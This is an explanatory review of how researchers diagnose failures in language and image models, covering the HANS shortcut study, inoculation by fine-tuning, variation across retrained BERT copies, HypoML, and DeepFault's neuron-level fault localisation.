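They trained four models on MNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) is a bag-of-words model, ESIM reads the words in order, and SPINN receives a grammatical tree with each sentence. BERT also has access to word order and, unlike the others, was first trained on a huge amount of general text. The table shows accuracy in per cent on the ordinary MNLI test set and on the half of HANS where the shortcuts fail.

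| Model | MNLI test set | Overlap, not entailed | Subsequence, not entailed | Constituent, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On the entailed half, the same models scored between 93% and 100%, which is close to what the shortcuts predict and far above chance. An overall HANS score would hide this pattern, because a model that always answers "entailment" gets 50%, the same as guessing.

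BERT's accuracy also varied widely between templates, which its averages don't show. It correctly rejected 39% of the pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". It got 0% when the conclusion swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and 0% on the passive sentences that the overlap shortcut misjudges.

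The test would mean little if people failed it too, so McCoy and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge a sample. They excluded the 105 who got any of the simple control questions wrong, and the remaining 95 were right 76% of the time. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%, which suggests that the labels are correct. Crowd workers in another study had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well as for models. Some of its sentences resemble ones that readers are known to misunderstand, such as "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), whereas the models' errors were nearly all on the non-entailed pairs.

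### Is it the data or the architecture?

McCoy and colleagues considered both explanations. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on subsequences and constituents after training on the same data, so they concluded that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts and that SPINN's trees helped it use that evidence. Support for this conclusion is thin, because SPINN's best score was 11% and it got slightly more of the entailed constituent pairs wrong than the other models did. Part of its advantage may come from a weaker tendency to answer "entailment".

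BERT provides a better argument. Earlier tests had shown that BERT is good at choosing a verb form that agrees with the subject, which requires telling the subject from the object. Yet it got every subject-object swap wrong. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT could distinguish the two but that nothing in MNLI taught it that the distinction matters for inference. This explanation assumes that training on MNLI had not erased what BERT had learned about grammar. They consider such a loss unlikely because MNLI is tiny compared with BERT's earlier training text.

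To test the data explanation, they added 30,000 new pairs from the same 30 templates to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retrained all four models. ESIM and BERT then scored 100% on all three kinds of non-entailed pair. SPINN scored 90% on overlap and 100% on the other two. The architectures had not changed, so these three models had failed because of the examples missing from MNLI. BERT and ESIM did as well as before on the ordinary MNLI test, while SPINN lost about three points.

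Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, did roughly the reverse with a larger and newer model, Llama-2-7B. They selected machine-written training pairs so that all the entailed pairs had complete overlap and none of the others did. As training went on, accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS dropped towards zero. So although counterexamples can remove the shortcut, training without them can strengthen it, even in a model pretrained on far more text than BERT.

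The perfect scores after retraining raise the same doubt as training on CheckList's tests: the models may have learned only the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, withholding six templates from training each time and testing on those. The results were mixed:

| Withheld pairs (none entailed) | BERT trained on MNLI only | BERT trained on MNLI and the other templates |
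|---|---|---|
| "The senators mentioned the artist" / "The artist mentioned the senators" | 0% | 100% |
| "Probably the artists saw the authors" / "The artists saw the authors" | 8% | 84% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" / "The presidents saw the tourists" | 39% | 8% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers" / "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 0% |

The results for passives are the most informative. In the experiment behind the last row, the training data still included passives with a correct conclusion, such as "The managers helped the senators", and BERT seems to have learned that a passive premise means "entailment". In another experiment, the only passives in the training data had incorrect conclusions. BERT then got all the passives with correct conclusions wrong, although it had got them all right before any extra training. The models that Luz de Araujo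 and Roth trained on CheckList's duplicate questions made the same kind of mistake, attaching a label to a sentence pattern.

BERT also improved on a challenge set that other researchers had built from comparisons, with new vocabulary and often implausible sentences. For example, "The cat is nastier than the dog" doesn't entail "The dog is nastier than the cat". BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. So it learned something beyond the templates, though less than a score of 100% on HANS suggests.

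These experiments left open how many counterexamples a model needs, which other researchers studied under the name "inoculation by fine-tuning". They also left open the effect of chance in training, which McCoy later measured by training 100 copies of BERT.

### What no bag-of-words model can do

Retraining succeeded for every model except DA. DA's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose only from 1% to 26%, and its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. DA is a bag-of-words model, which by definition ignores word order, and no training data can remove that limit.

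Let b(s) be the list of words in sentence s with the number of times each occurs. A bag-of-words model receives only these counts, so its label is some function f(b(premise), b(conclusion)). Take the premise "The senators were helped by the managers" and two possible conclusions:

b("The managers helped the senators") = b("The senators helped the managers") = {the: 2, managers: 1, senators: 1, helped: 1}

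The inputs to f are identical, so the model must give both conclusions the same label. But the premise entails only the first conclusion, so the model gets exactly one of them wrong. On a test made up of such pairs, its accuracy is 50% regardless of its weights or how long it trains. DA originally scored 100% on the passives when the conclusion followed and 0% when it did not, which fits this exactly.

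A bag-of-words model must get one of the two cases wrong, but it could be either. The model could correctly reject every subject-object swap by answering "not entailed" whenever the premise and conclusion have the same words. It would then also deny that "The doctor saw the lawyer" entails itself. HANS would not reveal this error because it contains no pairs in which the premise and conclusion are identical.

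After retraining, DA scored 100% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, presumably because single words like "unless" and "probably" give the answer away. Its failure on word order, by contrast, is a limitation of bag-of-words models in general. This attribution is unusually secure because it rests on a proof, so repeating the experiment with more such models would add nothing.

The same limit affects any network that represents a sentence by adding up a vector (a list of numbers) for each word, since a sum is the same in any order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". A network can distinguish them if it combines each word with its role, such as "cats" with "subject", before adding. They closely approximated the vectors inside seven language models with word-role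 combinations of this kind. They could also edit a vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. Modern language models therefore do not share the limit of bag-of-words models, so when they confuse who did what to whom, the confusion must have another cause.

### Language models on HANS and MNLI

BERT still learns the shortcuts with only ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) tested three copies on non-entailed pairs and reports average accuracies of 9.5% for overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. The copies differed a lot on overlap, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The best method for removing shortcuts without harming accuracy on entailed pairs raised the three averages to 55.5%, 19.3% and 34.7%.

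Newer models trained on MNLI can also rely on these shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA model and a Qwen model trained on a small part of MNLI got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right. The paper's method, which adds general guidance about the task, raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%.

Prompting a language model without training it on MNLI removes the original source of the shortcuts. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prompted several models this way with samples from HANS. On the non-entailed pairs, GPT-4 got 100% of the overlap pairs, 73.5% of the subsequence pairs and 80.0% of the constituent pairs right. It also got at least 95.8% of the entailed pairs right. LLaMA2-Chat-13B got only 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8% of the non-entailed pairs right. Mistral-7B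 scored nearly as well as GPT-4 on these, with 96.2%, 73.9% and 75.9%, but it got only about half of the entailed pairs right. It seems to have leaned towards answering "not entailed", so its high scores are weak evidence that it grasps grammar.

Adding a few solved examples to the prompt can help or harm. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, three examples from MNLI reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs from 83.8% to 38.7%, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that even one example greatly improved the scores of the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models they tested on HANS and other inference benchmarks. They used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so the examples may have helped mainly by showing what sort of answer to give. They also searched the training data of two models they had built and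 found almost no HANS sentences in it, so memorised answers probably don't explain those models' scores.

All these prompted models are at least two years old. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models in November 2026, most of them recent, though not on HANS. They deleted every noun from the test pairs, which leaves many of them impossible for a person to judge, and measured how much of its lead over guessing each model kept:

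R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

The seven models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% of their lead on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, an inference benchmark whose writers had tried to fool strong models. The way crowd workers wrote MNLI probably explains the difference. They often used words like "not" and "never" in contradictions, and a simple classifier given only the conclusion gets 54.3% of the labels right, compared with 33% for guessing.

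Copies of MNLI in the models' training data could also produce this result. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new pairs from Wikipedia text that was too recent for any tested model to have seen. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their lead on new pairs in MNLI's style than on new pairs without the telltale words, a difference that memorisation cannot explain. With the nouns left in, the models were right on 93% to 98% of the pairs without telltale words. They can evidently draw these inferences, but an MNLI score cannot show this, because relying on the telltale words gives the same answers as drawing the inferences. But the new pairs were not built around overlap, so they do not show whether the models would avoid the errors that HANS tests for.

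### Plausibility and grammar as shortcuts

HANS keeps plausibility constant, but a model may rely on plausibility elsewhere. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) asked models who did what in sentences like "The cat that the dog chased meowed", with up to six clauses nested inside one another. Half the sentences were implausible, such as "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 got about 80% of the questions right with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% with six. From three clauses on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and with six the average gap was over nine points. Versions that reasoned before answering were more accurate.

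Madhusudan and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models rely on plausibility when the grammar gets hard. They are probably right, but the implausible sentences also use verbs in ways that are rare in training data, such as "trumpeted at" and "pedaled past". HANS excluded such verbs. Without a similar control, unfamiliar wording could explain some of the gap.

Grammar can also become a shortcut. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that language models link grammatical patterns to subject areas. In their main example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but no meaning. This example is a weak test because a meaningless question has no clear right answer. "France" might be a reasonable response, since someone who mentions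 Paris may want to hear about France.

Their controlled experiment is better evidence. They trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 facts and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for instance, were written like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that only the grammar indicated the kind of fact. They then asked for the same facts in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact, such as the genre of a book or film. The largest model's accuracy fell from 94% to 40%, and that of the smaller two fell by 51 and 41 percentage points. When they replaced words in the original pattern with their opposites, the largest model still gave the trained answer 93% of the time.

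With random words in the pattern, though, its accuracy was only 13%, so grammar alone was rarely enough and the Paris example is not typical of this experiment. The experiment created the link between grammar and subject on purpose. It shows that models of all three sizes will learn such a link from the data, but it did not measure how often ordinary training data contains one.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the effect in models they had not trained, and report signs of it in OLMo-2-7B and GPT-4o when the models label the sentiment of tweets. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85% to 48% when the instruction followed a pattern from another subject area. It fell almost as far, from 59% to 24%, when they paraphrased the instructions and so changed the grammar, which suggests that something besides grammar contributed. On E-SNLI, a sentence-inference dataset, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 61%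 to 46%, but Llama-4-Maverick's fell only from 84% to 81%.

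## Retraining experiments that separate a model from its data and its class

The HANS researchers attributed BERT's errors to its training data because the errors disappeared when they changed the data but kept the architecture. Other researchers have changed the number of challenge examples in the training data, the random choices during training, and the information that accompanies each input. Their results also show how easily researchers can misidentify the cause of a model's errors in such experiments.

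### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a test that needs little extra training to tell a gap in the training data from a weakness of the model. They fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it after its main training has finished, using a small amount of the material that makes it fail, as in a vaccination.

1. Train a model on ordinary data, then measure its accuracy on an ordinary test set and on a challenge set. The difference between the two scores is the gap.
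2. Fine-tune the model on a small number of challenge examples kept apart for this purpose.
3. Measure both scores again.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- The gap closes and ordinary accuracy holds. The original training data lacked variety, and the model can handle the challenge.
- Neither score changes. The challenge set has exposed a fundamental weakness of the model.
- Ordinary accuracy falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. The two datasets conflict, perhaps because their labels occur in different proportions or because one contains telltale patterns that the other lacks.

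They tried the method on five "stress tests" for sentence inference, using the models ESIM and DA (the bag-of-words model that also failed on HANS). They also tried it on Adversarial SQuAD, a challenge set for reading comprehension, using the models BiDAF and QANet.

| Challenge set | What it contains | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the conclusion | Gap nearly closes, ordinary accuracy holds |
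| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the conclusion | Gap nearly closes, ordinary accuracy holds |
| Spelling errors | Misspellings such as "ordets" for "orders" | Little change in either score |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little change in either score |
| Numerical reasoning | Pairs of sentences about quantities | Gap closes, ordinary accuracy falls |
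| Adversarial SQuAD | A misleading sentence added to the passage | About 60% of the gap closes, ordinary score falls |

On word overlap and negation, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI. For instance, if a model scores 75% on ordinary pairs and 55% on the challenge set, closing 90% of the gap brings the challenge score to 73%. Liu and colleagues conclude that these two sets are difficult because of omissions in the training data that are easy to fix.

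That seems right, but it is little evidence about overlap or negation as concepts. Every altered conclusion ends in the same few words, so a model only has to learn to ignore those words. DA also closed the gap, although it cannot use word order, and it still failed on most of the non-entailed HANS overlap pairs after retraining. So the two tests of "overlap" measure different things, and success on one doesn't imply success on the other.

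Adversarial SQuAD has a similar weakness. In one example, the correct answer to a question about which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII is John Elway, but the passage ends with an invented sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". After retraining on 400 adversarial examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap, but its score on ordinary questions dropped by 7%. The misleading sentence always comes last, and the set's creators had already found that models trained on it can learn to ignore the last sentence. Doing so on ordinary passages would make the model miss some correct answers. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) points out that Liu and colleagues analysed question answering much less closely than inference.

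### Three rules that pass for arithmetic

One pair in the numerical test has the premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement and the conclusion that he has less than 750. To judge this pair properly, a model has to compare the two numbers. ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples and DA after 750, which would suggest that both had learned arithmetic almost at once.

Liu and colleagues found this implausible and looked for an easier explanation in the dataset. It has 7,596 pairs, divided equally among the three labels, and three rules are enough to label most of them:

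1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the conclusion contains one of these phrases, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. Otherwise only the premise contains one, and the answer is "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

(1,235 + 2,532 + 2,466) / 7,596 = 6,233 / 7,596 ≈ 82%

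None of these rules uses the size of any number. The challenge set had its own shortcuts, which a model could learn from a few examples. These shortcuts probably also explain why ordinary accuracy fell, since "more than" in a conclusion is not normally a sign that the pair is neutral.

The researchers left out a sixth stress test, on antonyms, because all its examples are contradictions. A model fine-tuned on it would learn to answer "contradiction" every time. A tester should therefore check how well a constant answer and a few simple word rules score on the challenge set before inoculating a model. If they score well, a closed gap proves very little.

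### When fine-tuning does not help

Spelling errors stayed hard for ESIM even after Liu and colleagues added a component that reads each word letter by letter. They conclude that the weakness goes beyond the way ESIM represents words. But this result covers one architecture and at most 1,000 challenge examples. It is much weaker than the proof that no bag-of-words model can use word order, and fine-tuning can fail in several ways even when the model class is capable.

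A retraining experiment can mislead if it uses too few examples. *Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) generated a larger numerical test from 30 sentence templates and fine-tuned BERT on it. BERT did well only after about 10,000 examples. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 would probably have blamed the model, but the result at 10,000 suggests that the problem was its MNLI training data.

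Rozen and colleagues then questioned that verdict too. They fine-tuned BERT on sentences with numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same sentence patterns with numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. They suggest that BERT mostly memorised how particular pairs of numbers compare, and call this an inherent weakness. However, the training sentences contained only twenty different numbers, which does little to make a model learn a general rule. To attribute the failure to the model, one would have to train it on many ranges and test it on a range left out of training.

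Their other test, on pairs like "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", gives a clearer result. After training on MNLI alone, BERT accepted nearly all the correct conclusions but rejected only 2% of the wrong ones, such as inferring "someone promised to lend Italy" from a sentence about a promise to lend Italy some land. Fine-tuning on 4,000 examples raised the rejection rate to about 90%. BERT still performed well on verbs that were not in the fine-tuning data, but it did worse on complex sentences when it was fine-tuned on simple sentences rather than complex ones. For repairing this failure, varying the sentence structure in the fine-tuning data therefore matters more than varying the verbs.

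Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tested two explanations for BERT's errors on HANS by looking at how many added training examples it needed. The HANS researchers' explanation was that BERT represents the grammar but doesn't use it for inference. If so, a few examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. If BERT instead doesn't represent the grammar, it should need many examples of each construction.

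"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" swapped the subject and object in sentences from MNLI and added the resulting pairs to BERT's training data. One pair consisted of "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" and "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". With 101 added pairs, BERT classified 53% of the HANS subject-object swaps correctly, and with 405 it classified 100% correctly. The improvement extended to other kinds of sentences. With 1,215 swapped pairs, accuracy on non-entailed pairs with relative clauses, such as "the banker who the tourists saw", rose from 33% to 83%. Adding pairs of scrambled sentences with random labels did not help, so the grammar in the added examples mattered. These results are good evidence that BERT encoded grammatical information that it wasn't using.

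Passives were the exception: accuracy on the non-entailed ones reached only 13% with 1,215 swapped pairs and 1% with 1,215 passive pairs. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack knowledge of passives and need far more examples. The HANS study supports the need for more examples, since BERT got all the passives right after training on 30,000 template pairs that included them. That result rules out the model class as the cause of the failure, although BERT may have learned only the templates.

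Training settings can also determine the outcome. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a version of RoBERTa that judges whether a statement follows from a table of facts, such as the details of a music album. They tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, and training did not converge with two of them. Someone who tried only those two might have concluded that the model could not adapt.

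With the remaining learning rate, the model improved on the challenge sets but got worse on ordinary data. After fine-tuning on 100 examples with altered statements, its accuracy on altered statements whose correct label had changed rose from 51% to 58%, while its accuracy on the main ordinary test set fell from 75% to 67%. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that fine-tuning does not help the model overcome its problems. Fine-tuning didn't solve them, but under Liu and colleagues' scheme this outcome suggests a conflict between the datasets rather than an incapable model.

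Liu and colleagues guarded against bad settings by trying several learning rates and reporting the best challenge score. Their stopping rule is more of a concern. They ended fine-tuning once accuracy on ordinary data had not improved for five passes through the challenge examples. A model already trained on ordinary data may never improve on it again, so fine-tuning could end after very few passes. Before fine-tuning, ESIM scored only 2.5% lower on length mismatch than on ordinary pairs, so there was little to repair.

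### One hundred copies of BERT

All these experiments compare a model before and after a change, so it matters how much the scores would have differed without one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial random weights of the classifier, the small final layer that turns BERT's output into a label.

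The copies' accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. They differed far more on some kinds of HANS pair. The table shows their accuracy in per cent on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

| Construction in the premise | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped: "The doctor visited the lawyer" | 0 | 19 | 66 |
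| Prepositional phrase: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause: "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive: "The senators were helped by the managers" | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A researcher who had trained only the worst copy would have reported that BERT ignores the difference between subject and object, while one who had trained only the best would have reported that BERT does somewhat better than guessing (50% on HANS). Both would have seen about 84% accuracy on MNLI and had no reason to suspect that their model was unusual.

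Variation between copies affects comparisons between models even more. The standard deviation for subject-object swaps is 17 points. If two architectures have the same true average and this standard deviation, the difference between one copy of each has a standard deviation of 17 × √2 ≈ 24 points. A researcher could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a better architecture. With ten copies of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 17 × √(2/10) ≈ 7.6 points.

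The retraining results of the HANS study fall outside this spread. When the researchers trained BERT on the other templates but not the swaps, its accuracy on swaps rose from 0% to 100%, well above the best of the 100 copies. The fall from 39% to 8% on pairs joined by "and" is less certain, but 8% is still below the worst copy.

A score of 0% on swaps is partly due to chance, because other copies with the same data and architecture did much better. Chance differences between copies can't explain the failure on passives, since no copy got more than 4% right. That failure must come from something all the copies share, which could be MNLI, the architecture or the pretrained weights.

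All 100 copies also gave the wrong answer to the same 526 of the 9,815 ordinary MNLI pairs. Some of these pairs are probably mislabeled. In one, the premise states that 58 percent of a hospital company's beds are empty, and the conclusion adds "said the report". The pair is labeled as entailment, although the premise mentions no report. So when every copy fails on an example, the tester should check the label before attributing the failure to the model class.

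McCoy and colleagues think the copies differ because many sets of weights fit MNLI equally well, and each copy reaches one of them by chance. They suggest using architectures with a stronger built-in preference for grammatical rules, or training data that covers more constructions. The experiment by Min and colleagues supports changing the data, because 405 swapped pairs brought average accuracy on swaps to 100%. A failure that appears in only some copies can therefore still be due to the data, if the data doesn't determine whether a copy learns the concept.

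### Repeating the pretraining

All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT, so comparing them could not show how much depends on chance in pretraining. McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would increase the variation. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times, each time with different initial weights and a different order of training text, and fine-tuned each version five times on MNLI.

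The guess was correct. Two models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning agreed on 88.3% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, compared with 81.9% for two models with different pretraining. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining runs. On ordinary MNLI pairs, the drop in agreement was smaller, from 93.6% to 90.1%.

Sellam and colleagues distinguish a finding about one trained model from a finding about the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data and training method. Thousands of papers describe BERT, but most such research uses a few publicly released sets of weights. The original BERT even seems to be unusual, because Sellam and colleagues had trouble matching its scores on all tasks at once when they followed its published recipe.

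To draw conclusions about a procedure, they average over pretraining runs:

θ̂ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

Here Lⱼ is the test score of the model from run j. The average is uncertain because the runs and the test examples are both limited in number. To measure this uncertainty, their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, resamples both the runs and the test examples 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average each time. To compare two procedures, it computes the difference between their averages in each redraw. The share of redraws in which the difference reverses serves as the p-value, and a small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

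They applied it to gender bias in models that work out whom a pronoun refers to. The bias score is the correlation between a model's tendency to link an occupation with men or women and the real share of women in that occupation. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across pretraining runs. Further pretraining on text with randomly swapped pronouns lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). But the treated models' scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so a researcher who compared one treated model with one unrelated untreated model could have found that the treatment increased bias.

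Pretraining from scratch on the swapped text seemed to do better still, with an average of 0.19. When Sellam and colleagues resampled only the training runs, the p-value for this further improvement was 0.005, which most researchers would accept as proof. When they also resampled the 60 occupations in the test, the p-value rose to 0.132. Many training runs are therefore not enough if the test is small.

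### Training with and without extra information

*HypoML* (Wang, Alexander and colleagues, 2020) changed the information in each input. If a model has already learned a concept, such as how to recognise a rotated object, extra information about that concept should not help it much.

The HypoML software compares two models with the same architecture. During training, the informed model receives extra information about the concept with every input, and the plain model receives random noise instead. Testing both models with and without the extra information gives four sets of results. HypoML makes all six comparisons between these sets and uses fixed rules to decide whether each of 12 hypotheses is confirmed, rejected or left unproven. Most of the argument depends on four of the comparisons.

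| Comparison | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Informed model with the information, plain model without it | Informed model is better | The information is useful, and the plain model had not adequately learned the concept |
| Informed model with and without the information | Better with it | The informed model uses the information |
| Both models without the information | Informed model is worse | Training with the information weakened its use of the original input |
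| Plain model with and without the information | Any difference | Probably a flaw in the model's design or training |

In Wang and colleagues' main example, a small convolutional network sorts pictures of clothes into ten kinds, such as coats, sandals and bags. They rotated every picture by a random angle and put it in one quarter of a larger image. The extra information was an upright copy of the picture in the next quarter. The informed model did better than the plain one when it had the upright copy and worse when it did not. HypoML therefore rejects the hypothesis that the plain model had learned to deal with rotation.

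The informed model need not have learned anything about rotation, because it could ignore the rotated picture and classify the upright one. That would explain why it did better with the extra picture and worse without it. The experiment shows that upright clothes are easier to recognise, but supplying only the angle would be a fairer test of whether the model learns about rotation.

Another of their tests has a more serious flaw. To find out whether knowing an object's real size would help, they added a copy of each picture scaled to a realistic size. They drew that size from a range they had set for each kind of clothing, so the size partly revealed which kind it was.

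The control in the last row of the table failed too. The plain model had seen only noise in the extra quarter, so a picture there should not have affected its accuracy. But the picture lowered accuracy in the rotation test, and the copy with the original brightness raised it in a test with randomly brightened or darkened pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the plain model may have been able to use the extra picture because it resembled the main one.

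HypoML's rules can reject but never confirm the hypothesis that the plain model has already learned the concept. When Wang and colleagues added each picture's average brightness as extra information, nearly all the hypotheses remained unproven. The network may already have learned average brightness, or brightness may be useless for recognising clothes. Extra information can reveal a missing concept only if the task depends on that concept.

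The statistical tests also account only for chance in the choice of test pictures. Wang and colleagues trained one plain and one informed model for each concept, so some of the differences between the models might come from the training run, as happened with BERT. They describe the examples as demonstrations of the software and warn that a larger network might learn a concept this small one missed.

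### Models that outsiders cannot retrain

Each pretraining run for the MultiBERTs took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. Outsiders also lack both the training data and the weights of most commercial models, but they can still carry out parts of these experiments.

Putting solved examples in the prompt is the closest substitute for inoculation. If a few examples of subject-object swaps also correct a model's errors on other constructions, the model was probably already capable of applying the concept but had not done so. If they don't help, the cause remains unknown, as it does after unsuccessful fine-tuning. Examples can also teach a shortcut. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, three examples from MNLI seem to have taught GPT-3.5 one. The examples should therefore have balanced labels, and the test should include constructions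 that they do not cover.

The testing half of HypoML needs no retraining either. A tester can ask the same question with and without extra information about one concept, for example by spelling out "strawberry" before asking for a count. The failed controls in HypoML are a reason to also try irrelevant text of the same length, in case any addition to the prompt changes the answers.

When the suspected cause is the training data, a tester can change the test data instead. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ruled out memorisation by using inference pairs based on text too recent for the tested models to have seen.

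Researchers can also run the training experiment on an open model and then look for the same failure in a commercial one, as Shaib and colleagues did with OLMo-2 and GPT-4o. The experiment shows that a certain kind of data can cause the failure, but not that it did so in the commercial model, whose training data may be quite different.

The effect of chance in training is the hardest to isolate. Asking a commercial model the same question ten times measures how much its answers vary, but all ten answers come from the same weights, whereas the 100 copies of BERT behaved differently because their weights differed. Comparing successive versions of a commercial model doesn't isolate chance either, because the company has usually changed the data and the training method as well. Unless the company tests several training runs itself, a failure in its model could be specific to that one training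 run.

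## Image classifiers: ranking suspicious neurons with DeepFault

Retraining can show whether a failure comes from the data or the model class, but not which part of a network produces the wrong answer. *DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) applies a standard method for narrowing down where a bug is in a program to the neurons of image classifiers. Like a behavioural test, it starts with a set of inputs, some of which the network gets wrong, but it then examines the inside of the network. It takes the trained network as given, whereas tools such as *DeepLocalize* (2021) look for errors in the code that defines and trains the network.

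### Finding the faulty line in a program

The method is called spectrum-based fault localisation. It calculates suspiciousness scores from a "spectrum", a record of which parts of a program ran during each test.

*VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small program that calculates a fee. The program multiplies amounts over 200 by 0.20 instead of 0.10, and two of the five tests fail. The scores in the table come from the Tarantula formula, which gives 1 to a part of the program that runs only in failing tests and 0 to a part that runs only in passing ones.

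| Part of the program | Failing tests that run it (of 2) | Passing tests that run it (of 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the amount by 0.20 (the bug) | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Check whether the amount is over 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Return the fee | 2 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Add 5 for priority | 1 | 2 | 0.43 |
| Add a flat 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

The check in the second row is correct, but it scores high because the program always runs it just before the faulty line. The programmer can use the scores only to decide where to look first, and then has to read the code to find the mistake.

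### From lines to neurons

A neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the neuron's activation. Eniser and colleagues treat a neuron as "active" when its activation is above a fixed threshold, so they can count active neurons instead of executed lines of code.

1. Run the trained network on labelled test images and record which neurons are active for each image. DeepFault considers only the hidden neurons, which lie between the input and output layers.
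2. For each neuron, count four combinations: active on a wrongly classified image (AF, for "active, failing"), active on a correctly classified one (AP), not active on a wrongly classified one (NF) and not active on a correctly classified one (NP). DeepFault does this separately for each class, because images of the same class tend to activate the same neurons.
3. Turn the four counts into a suspiciousness score, rank the neurons and select the top few. If two neurons tie, the one closer to the output ranks higher.
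4. Take images that the network classified correctly and alter them slightly so that the selected neurons become more active. Then check whether the network still gets them right.

Eniser and colleagues tried three formulas from software engineering:

Tarantula = [AF / (AF + NF)] / [AF / (AF + NF) + AP / (AP + NP)]

Ochiai = AF / √[(AF + NF) × (AF + AP)]

D* = AFᵉ / (AP + NF), where the tester chooses the exponent e

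The formulas can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose a network classifies 20 images wrongly and 80 correctly. Neuron A is active on most of the wrongly classified images and a quarter of the correctly classified ones, while neuron B is active on half of the wrongly classified images and hardly any of the correctly classified ones.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 18 | 10 |
| AP | 20 | 5 |
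| NF | 2 | 10 |
| NP | 60 | 75 |
| Tarantula | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.25) ≈ 0.78 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.89 |
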